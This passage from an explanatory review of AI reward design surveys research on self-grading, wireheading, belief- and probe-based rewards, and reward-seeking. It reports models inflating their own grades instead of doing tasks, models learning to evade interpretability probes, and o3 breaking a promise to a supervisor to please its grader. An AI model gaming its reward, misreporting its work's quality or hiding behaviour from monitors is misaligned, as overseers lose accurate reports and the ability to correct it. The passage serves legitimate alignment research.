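| None (original model) | 68.6 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Correct answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 |
| Checker | 74.6 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 58.0 |
| Checker and self-certainty | 82.3 | 63.6 | 84.3 | 73.2 |

Rewarding self-certainty ruined the smaller model. The larger one improved on competition-style problems but got worse at GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The two models were trained on different problems, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

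A model trained on the checker alone gradually stopped putting its final answer in a box, which the grading program requires. Adding self-certainty to the reward preserved the format, while the checker kept the model from becoming overconfident. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that confidence rewards mainly teach a model to present its answers properly. It also suggests that confidence rewards have a modest role alongside a reward that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The checker can still make mistakes, which the model might eventually learn to exploit.

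### When the model's grade is its reward

The Countdown verdict was tied to a fact that the model could easily check. Africa and Ting studied what happens when the grade isn't tied to anything. They first prove that a model gets more reward by setting its own grade than by doing the task honestly.

Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1. The agent can always choose an action that produces a reward of 1, such as writing down a perfect grade, while honest work earns at most h on average, where h is less than 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that always awards itself full marks collects

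1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

Now suppose the agent does one step of honest work and then does as well as it possibly can. It collects at most

h + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference between the two is at least 1 − h, which is always positive. With γ = 0.9 and h = 0.8, for example, permanent full marks are worth 10, and a single honest step reduces this to at most 9.8. The same holds for every discount factor below 1, so making the agent short-sighted does not help. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker had to become fairly sure that its delusion box was real before using it, but a model that grades itself has no such discovery to make, because its designers let it set its own reward.

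The proof describes the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't imply that the answers will get worse. If the reward depends only on the grade, a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward when both get full marks.

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

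| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The important comparison is between Honest and Selfgrade. The model gets the same instructions and writes a grade in both, so any difference must come from whether the grade controls the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The model had learned to give itself almost full marks and had largely stopped doing the task.

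Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control of the reward accounts for about 0.37. They interpret the remaining 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. Some of it may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model could give it a high grade without being far wrong. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

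Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was also much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, than for summaries. Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This fits the proof, since answering well doesn't lower a model's reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, inflating the grade is input tampering, because the model learned to falsify the report of how good its answer was. The program passes the grade on unchanged as the reward, so even the narrowest definition of wireheading arguably covers this inflation. In the Honest condition, an inflated grade was only inaccurate, because the model gained no reward by overrating a summary.

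The simplest remedy, which the experiment tested, is to let the model grade itself but base its reward on something else. Another is to use the grades only for comparison. Yang and colleagues describe Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a model scores several of its own answers and then trains to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. If the model gave every answer full marks, it would have no difference to learn from, so inflating all its grades would not help it. The model could still come to prefer answers that it overrates, which brings back the problem of the wrong majority.

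Africa and Ting tested only two fairly small models on three tasks, and the models could tamper simply by writing a higher number. Larger models might not tamper, or might do so less obviously. Separating the grade from the reward may also stop being enough to prevent inflated grades. If a model could predict that people would use its grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it, it could inflate them even when they have no effect on its training.

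## Rewards read from a model's beliefs and activations

A model that grades its own answers can raise its reward by writing a higher number. Designers can avoid this by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of a written grade. This is the strongest theoretical case for an internal-state reward, because an agent that values a state of the world, as represented in its own world model, gains nothing by falsifying its observations.

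### Valuing the world instead of the view

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed such a reward as a remedy for the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker and goal seeker compute their utility, the quantity they maximize, from their observations, so a false observation counts as much as a true one. Hibbard's agent instead learns a model of the world from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model.

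Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting. He judges that they are reasonably happy, although he isn't observing them. Because he cares about their happiness, he wants to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

An agent is usually unsure of the true state of the world, so it takes an average:

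U = P(z₁ | h) × u(z₁) + P(z₂ | h) × u(z₂) + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the possible states, u is the utility of each, and h is everything the agent has observed and done. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 1 to a parcel on the doorstep and 0 to a parcel in the van. If it tapes a picture of a delivered parcel over its camera, its observations match a successful delivery. But h includes the taping, so its model still predicts that the parcel is in the van, and U stays near 0.

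### A sensor that the agent can override

In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, a light stays on or off for four steps and then takes a new state at random. The agent watches the light through a sensor and gets a reward of 1 each time it guesses the next state correctly. It can also override the sensor and make it show anything.

The agent first learns how its world works during a training period. When it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent's model represents the light and the sensor separately. The designer's description of the target, "the environment variable that is observed", then matches the light.

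An agent that leaves the sensor alone can predict the light with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

If it keeps overriding the sensor, it loses track of the light and guesses correctly only half the time. Under a reward for matching the sensor's reading, however, it could set the reading to agree with every guess:

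| What the guess must match | Sensor left alone | Sensor always overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The light, according to the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable it never sees and must infer from two it does see. The pattern connecting them has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step, so the agent's inferences become less reliable the longer it blinds itself.

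Both examples depend on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by covering its sensors. He also gives no proof that covers a broad class of agents.

A practical difficulty is that the designer has to describe the target before the agent has learned its model. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent must find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. It may find no match, or several. Hibbard expects the approach to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what kinds of things exist. He repeats the proposal in a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

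### The same belief in a different notation

Everitt and colleagues worked out when this kind of reward removes the motive for input tampering. In their version, the agent's predictive model condenses its history into a belief state, a list of numbers that the reward function takes as input.

The numbers mean something only in combination with the model that produced them. One model might write 90 percent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that the parcel is on the doorstep, and the reward is the first number in the list:

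| What the robot believes | Reward with the first model | Reward with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel is probably on the doorstep | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The parcel is probably still in the van | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the robot switches from the first model to the second, it is rewarded for failing to deliver, even though its reward function hasn't changed. Tampering could cause such a switch, but so could ordinary further training.

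The agent's response to a change in its predictive model depends on whether it is protective or indifferent, as does its response to a change in its reward function. A protective agent, which would preserve its reward function, may also have reason to preserve its predictive model, so it could resist training that would improve its predictions. But it could accept the new model if its reward function changed to match.

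An indifferent agent scores all future beliefs with its present model and plans as though that model would guide its later actions. Everitt and colleagues' causal diagram then has no path from the agent's actions through its future models to its reward, so the agent has no reason to influence those models. This also rules out wishful thinking. If a robot considers editing its memory to say "delivered", its present model predicts that the parcel will still be in the van. The designers must also keep the agent from using its future models as evidence about the world.

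Both results assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, just as current-reward-function optimization assumes a private reward function.

### Reading the beliefs correctly

An agent with no motive to tamper with its beliefs can still exploit a reward function that misinterprets them. Suppose the function gives full reward both for the belief "the parcel is on the right doorstep" and for the belief "the parcel is on the neighbour's doorstep". The robot can then earn full reward by leaving every parcel at whichever house is closer, while knowing where it left them. So belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function accurately determines from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. Everitt and colleagues think this is possible in principle, because the beliefs of an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keep a stable relationship to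 states of the world.

The belief state must also contain the facts the reward depends on. Training a model only to predict observations gives it no incentive to represent a fact unless that fact could affect a later observation. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so a good model has to represent where the real ones are. If the fakes were permanent and filled the whole view, the model could omit the real diamonds without predicting less accurately.

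Instead of the belief state, the reward function could use the agent's entire history, which contains at least as much information. In the small gridworld, for example, it could give a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. But a designer who knew the right moves in advance could simply program them. The belief state is more convenient because it condenses a long history into what the agent needs for planning.

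### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Language models have no belief state that a designer laid out in advance, but probes can estimate from their activations whether a claim is likely to be true. In its simplest form, a probe calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

where a₁, a₂ and so on are activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability.

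In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards and applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small model from Google.

Gemma first answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims, checked them by searching the web and labelled each as supported or hallucinated. It also labelled Gemma's attempts to repair false claims. Four probes, slightly more complex than the formula above, learned to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. The training loop then works like this:

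1. A probe locates the factual claims in Gemma's answer.
2. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false.
3. When that probability is high, Gemma receives a separate prompt. It chooses whether to maintain, withdraw or correct the claim, and writes a reply.
4. One of two further probes, one for withdrawals and one for corrections, estimates the probability that the reply has dealt with the problem.
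5. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, an answer credits the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and the trained model corrects this to 7.

The reward for a reply is

r = legibility × staying on topic × probe score

and the original Gemma grades the first two factors in words. Multiplying them means that a garbled reply earns little even if it gets a high score from the probe. Withdrawing a claim is easier to learn than correcting it, so the researchers also steered the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 withdrawals.

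### Where the 58 percent comes from

On questions the model had not trained on, the full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Much of that reduction comes from using the probes while the model writes:

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Original model, with probes flagging claims and its replies inserted into the answer | About 31% |
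| Trained model, with its replies kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with the best of 32 replies inserted into the answer | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 percent into three parts. Ten points come from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with, and 13 come from replies that resolve individual errors. The other 35 come from inserting the replies into the answer, which makes the rest of it more accurate. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, suggests that an early correction keeps the model from building later claims on a mistake. The original Gemma gets much of this benefit without the training, so the reward alone achieved less than the full 58 percent.

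The full system still leaves many errors in place. The probes catch 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrects 22 percent and properly withdraws 36 percent, but fails to deal with the other 42 percent.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with self-grading. They had the untrained Gemma write 256 replies to each flagged claim, then selected the best using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10. Selecting by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contain better information for ranking its replies than its written grades do. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

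The trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, which matters because a model could reduce its hallucinations just by saying less. Inserting replies lowered the average to 59.1. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most 1 point, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9 percent of them. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made an answer break down.

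These checks cover the obvious side effects well. The study is weaker in its use of Gemini for both the probes' labels and the final evaluation. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes learn the same mistake and the evaluation counts it as a success. The researchers audited labels by hand, which reduces but doesn't eliminate this risk.

### A frozen copy as the judge

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed replies written by the model being trained. Goodfire ran the probes on the trained model itself only after training.

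This matters because a model can raise a probe's score in two ways. It can write something different, or it can write the same thing but represent it differently inside. If y is the reply, θ the model's present parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and θ₀ its original ones, the two arrangements are

live reader: r = probe(activations of θ on y)

frozen reader: r = probe(activations of θ₀ on y)

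If the copy of the model that reads the reply is frozen, training can raise the reward only by changing the reply. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful practice tasks, gives the same reason for freezing the copy.

A frozen reader is therefore closer to an external judge built from the model's earlier state than to an internal-state reward. Prasad and colleagues point out that the activations could come from a different model instead of a copy of the one in training, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes on a separate frozen judge. Copying the original Gemma was practical because the same probes could later work on the trained model. Confidence rewards, by contrast, normally come from the model in training.

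Freezing also solves the notation problem, because the probe always reads the notation it was trained on, and a change in how the trained model represents truth can't reverse the probe's scores. But the copy stops learning, so the frozen Gemma keeps any false beliefs it started with, whereas Hibbard's agent revises its judgments as evidence arrives. If the trained model learns a fact that the copy has wrong, the reward may push it back towards the error. The model may also find false replies that the copy represents as true, which is ordinary reward hacking of an external judge.

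### Does training on a detector spoil it?

Safety researchers hope to use probes to catch models that lie or scheme, but many object to using the same tools in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique" because it destroys developers' ability to notice misbehaviour when they most need it.

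A related argument is that developers who train only on a model's behaviour can still examine its written reasoning and its activations. If they train on the activations and the warnings stop, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the problem, and they may have no independent detector left for finding out which.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts part of this objection. It agrees that a model will learn to fool a probe if the training algorithm works backwards through the probe and adjusts the activations to change the probe's score. Goodfire's main reply is that running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes selected replies about equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than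 changing its representations.

Goodfire also proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping different ones for testing. The training tools must use little compute, but a developer can run slow, thorough tests before releasing a model. Goodfire acknowledges that such solutions are hypothetical for now, and that many current tools share an assumption about how networks represent information, which limits how independent the tests could be.

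The transfer of the probes does not show that they would survive pressure on a model's activations, because a frozen reader gives the model no direct reason to disguise those activations. The transfer is also weaker evidence if the activations changed very little, as they may have. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes models whose activations were almost identical before and after reinforcement learning, and points out that such models can't test whether a probe survives change. Prasad and colleagues say that further training might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

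*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that models trained against probes sometimes become honest and sometimes learn to evade the probes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models can evade a probe even when it affects training only through the reward.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defends research on these methods but does not claim that they are safe to use in the most capable models. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow outputs as a proxy but forbid activations. He thinks a probe can be useful even if the model could learn to fool it, as long as the desired behaviour is easier to learn. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so,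 because this could push the model towards representations that no probe can read.

In the discussion below Nanda's essay, one commenter compares probes with reward models, which developers have long trained to score a language model's answers. A typical reward model is a language model with a simple readout on its last layer, so it is much like a probe. Another commenter is more worried and expects companies to adopt any profitable method until somebody shows that it teaches models to hide things. Nanda thinks researchers could show this fairly easily if it happened. They disagree more about who should have to produce this evidence, and when, than about how probes work.

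Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models but thinks a different design might avoid the objection. Like Hibbard, he uses humans as his example. A person can feel distress on learning that a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. He argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently, so rewards change what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that the reward depends on.

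Byrnes later cautioned that if an agent happens to hit on a deceptive plan that a probe misses, the reward will still make it repeat the plan. He doesn't consider the human arrangement very robust either, since people can learn to avoid whatever triggers an unpleasant social reaction. For language models, one commenter suggests applying probe-based rewards to the parameters responsible for desires but not to those responsible for beliefs. It is unclear whether such separate parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

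## Which kind of reward gives more predictable behaviour in new situations

A system that never tampers with its reward may still behave unexpectedly when its circumstances change. Suppose the delivery company moves its robot to another town but keeps the same reward. Later, the battery ages and runs down twice as fast, which changes the robot's needs but not the streets. Finally, the company decides it wants parcels left in lockers instead of on doorsteps. An internal-state reward might help with one of these changes and make no difference to another.

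### Judging by one measure and training on another

Designers usually train an agent on the same measure they judge it by. In the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues, they keep one measure, fitness, for judging the agent and search for whatever training reward leads to the highest fitness:

best reward = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in the lifetime of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the agent's fitness, and the average covers many sampled environments. If the candidates include a reward for fitness itself, the best reward can't do worse than that one. In the foraging world with the hidden food, the best reward did several hundred times better than the fitness reward.

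Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a separate training reward helps because it makes up for the agent's limitations. In one experiment, they let the agent see food but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that plans three steps ahead gets no guidance from a food reward when the food is six steps away. An extra reward for doing something it hasn't done recently keeps it searching. At some planning depths, the best reward helped at least as much as planning two steps further. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the food from anywhere, rewarding food alone was optimal.

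*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* predicts that searching for a reward function will be most useful when environments vary, when they change over time, or when agents have short lives. But a reward that compensates for one agent's weaknesses may not suit another, so designers may have to search again whenever they improve the agent. Booth, Knox and colleagues confirmed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that a reward function can fit one learning algorithm and its settings too closely, and they saw the same problem when they watched experts design rewards by hand.

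### Hunger, thirst and the way to the water

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) applied the framework to an agent with two needs. The agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Each environment had food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10 percent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

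The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, all of which depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Each agent started from scratch and learned for 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Thirst lowers a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so it avoids a loss of roughly 0.4, a little less than the 0.51 that an agent gains from a meal if it isn't thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough. The bottom row shows a higher reward for a thirsty agent, which looks odd, but agents were so rarely free of hunger that the researchers left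 that row out of their analysis of thirst.

The penalty worked across environments because thirst always returned at the same rate and always prevented eating. Only the locations of the food and water changed, and each agent learned those for itself. If thirsty agents could eat, the same penalty would lead them to make pointless trips to the water.

This is weaker evidence for internal rewards than it seems, because the search never considered a reward for an outside event, such as reaching the water. Singh and colleagues did include outside features in another experiment. The agent lived in a similar grid with two boxes and had to open a closed box and eat the food before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty when a box was half open (−0.01 instead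 of −0.05). Agents therefore practised opening empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Boxes worked the same way in every environment, so an outside feature was as useful here as thirst had been in the other grid. A reward's usefulness in new environments seems to depend on whether the rewarded feature keeps its meaning there, not on whether the feature is inside the agent.

### A reward can carry over when a policy doesn't

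In both experiments, each agent learned a new policy for its own environment. The reward function carried over, but nobody tested whether a trained policy would. In the hungry-thirsty world, the policy that the researchers examined closely took the agent back and forth between food and water. Its choices in the other rooms, where it had little experience, were mostly random. If that agent had started in one of those rooms with its learning switched off, its route would have been hard to predict.

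Sorg and colleagues tested directly whether a reward function transfers. They built two grid worlds, each with a spot that the agent's model of the world got wrong. One had a dark room where the agent couldn't tell two cells apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the food. The reward combined eating, trying actions the agent had seldom tried, and a penalty for entering places where its model made errors. The researchers found the best weights for each world and then swapped them:

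| Training reward | Meals per 1,000 steps, dark room | Meals per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best weights for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best weights for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Rounded weights | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Best agent for comparison | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The swapped weights worked almost as well as the original ones. This supports the idea that internal rewards can suit environments their designers have not seen, because model error is an internal variable with the same meaning in both worlds. Sorg and colleagues call the result a small and preliminary illustration. That is fair, since in both worlds the agent did well by taking a longer route around a single trouble spot, and it learned from scratch each time.

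### When the policy learns the wrong cue

A well-known failure of a policy in a new environment comes from CoinRun, a platform game. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray.

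*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* explains how unrewarded traits spread using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's frequency ∝ Cov(trait, reward)

where the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward go together. Suppose that half of an agent's attempts reach the coin and earn a reward of 1, and that the agent runs right in all of those and in a fifth of the others. It then runs right in 60 percent of attempts, and the covariance is

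0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2.

A trait that matched the reward perfectly would have a covariance of 0.25, so training favours running right almost as strongly as reaching the coin. In a small simulation, the paper confirms that a trait with no effect on reward becomes more common when it is positively correlated with reward and less common when negatively correlated. Such a trait can't spread if no attempt displays it.

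A robot rewarded for its battery level could still learn to look for blue signs instead of chargers if the two appeared together in training, because the covariance between the signs and the reward doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

After training, a robot can still compute a reward from its battery level in every new town, whereas human ratings and answer keys are usually no longer available. A robot that keeps learning from this reward can correct a mistaken habit after some failures. But its policy also keeps changing, so the tests it passed at the factory predict its behaviour less well over time.

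Developers can already predict some of what happens during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation borrowed from population genetics,

dR/dt = κησ

where R is the average reward, σ is the spread of rewards among a model's attempts at the same task, and κη is a constant for the training method. If all attempts earn the same reward, σ is zero and the model stops improving. With the constant fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79. This is a good result, but it concerns how fast reward rises in training. The CoinRun agent's reward would have risen just as predictably.

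### Wanting salt for the first time

The robot's ageing battery is a different kind of change, because the agent's needs change while the outside world stays the same. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested how rats respond to such a change. Each time one metal lever slid into the cage, a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

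The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a lack of salt, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the other levers did not increase. Several days later, when their bodies had enough salt again, some of the old aversion returned.

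Many learning algorithms store a single value for each cue, based on the rewards that followed it. For the salt lever that value would be negative, and it would stay negative until the rat had tasted salt in its new state. These rats must have remembered what the lever led to, a salty taste, and worked out afresh what that was worth:

value of a cue = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | cue) × r(outcome, present need)

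Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula could be used to calculate r. As with food, the same dose of salt has a negative reward for a rat that has enough salt and a positive one for a rat that is short of it. The lever's value therefore changes sign when the rat becomes short of salt, even if the rat has had no new experience of salt.

An agent needs three things to revalue its actions like this:

- a memory of what each cue or action leads to, separate from how rewarding it was
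- a current reading of its needs
- a reward rule that already covers states the agent has never been in.

A homeostatic reward provides only the rule for what is rewarding, and the agent still has to learn how to act. The agents in the hungry-thirsty world stored a separate value for every combination of location, hunger and thirst, so they would have had to experience a new need before they could learn how to act on it.

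Rats don't always revalue either. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge suggest that those rats were relying on memories of how good an action's result had been, whereas a distinctive cue evokes a memory of the taste itself. In their formula, the brain adds log κ to a cue's learned value, where κ is 1 in the state the animal learned in and grows with need. But the other two levers became no more attractive, so κ must apply only to cues for salt, and the rat must still remember which lever signals salt for the formula to work.

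Byrnes describes a design with this ability in an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. One set of learned functions predicts the concrete consequences of a plan, such as how much salt it will bring. A simpler function then scores the plan using those predictions and the body's current state. Byrnes likes this design for AI because engineers could read the predictions and immediately change the scoring. He admits that he has no specific proposal for which consequences an AI should predict.

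This design can work for external goals as well as bodily needs, because the ability to revalue outcomes comes from storing them separately from their worth. The delivery robot could predict separately whether a plan will leave the parcel on the doorstep or in a locker. If those predictions were accurate and the company changed the points to favour lockers, the robot would switch to lockers without retraining.

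Fast revaluation can make an agent harder to predict from its past behaviour. Someone who had seen a rat avoid the salt lever 50 times would have expected it to do so again. To predict the change, they would have needed to know the rat's salt level and how its brain uses that information. Similarly, a company that tests its robot only with a full battery learns little about what the robot will do when the battery is nearly empty.

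### Do trained systems seek reward?

When the company switches to lockers, the robot's response depends on what it has learned. If it has learned only habits, it will keep using doorsteps until further training changes those habits. If it pursues its reward, it will use lockers as soon as it learns they earn points. If it pursues what the company wants, it will use them as soon as the company asks, even while the reward program still counts doorsteps.

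Turner's 2022 essay argues that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Simple training algorithms use reward as a multiplier:

change in the policy ∝ reward × ∇log π(action)

A high reward makes the agent's last action more likely in similar situations, and the policy doesn't need to represent reward for this to happen. The CoinRun agent fits this account well, since it pursued neither its reward nor the coin.

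Byrnes's essay is about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent comes to want the things in its model that predict reward. The reward signal could be one of those things, so he distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which competes with other desires, from a strong one that leaves room for nothing else. He expects that any such drive would be weak. One reason is that learning depends on the prediction error,

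δ = actual reward − predicted reward

and stops when δ is zero. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 10. When she later finds out that sweets work by causing certain signals in her brain, her predictions are already correct. So δ stays at zero, and nothing makes her want the brain signals themselves.

By the same reasoning, an agent could develop a desire for reward when concrete goals predict reward badly. If every new task rewards something different, the agent will keep making prediction errors until it finds an idea that predicts reward in all the tasks, such as "whatever the grader checks for".

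Højmark and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. They trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy read that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents rather than just stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or treat it as a test.

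They used two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The trend was similar for harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models sided more and more with the grader over other authorities as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to hack its rewards. Beliefs about the grader shifted the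 original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, that trained systems hardly ever pursue reward. They fit his more modest claim that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, and they also fit the weak drive Byrnes describes. The experiment can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

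For a training course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One such project on another model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or its training.

Someone who knew what the late version of o3 believed about its grader could have predicted its choices fairly well. Like the salt-deprived rats, it behaved differently when the value of an outcome changed. But developers may not know what a model believes about its grader, or may use the model where there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing then makes a reward seeker behave as its developers intend.

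### Why more variety may not help

The obvious remedy in CoinRun is to move the coin around during training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that similar variety would stop reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets full reward in every environment, just like a model that does what its developers intend.

More varied training may even favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

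A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by a trick that works only there or by reasoning about its grader, which works everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 1,000 and reasoning about the grader with a weight of 1. Training lasts 12 rounds, divided equally among the environments, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works in it:

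| Number of environments | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096,000 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 4,096 |

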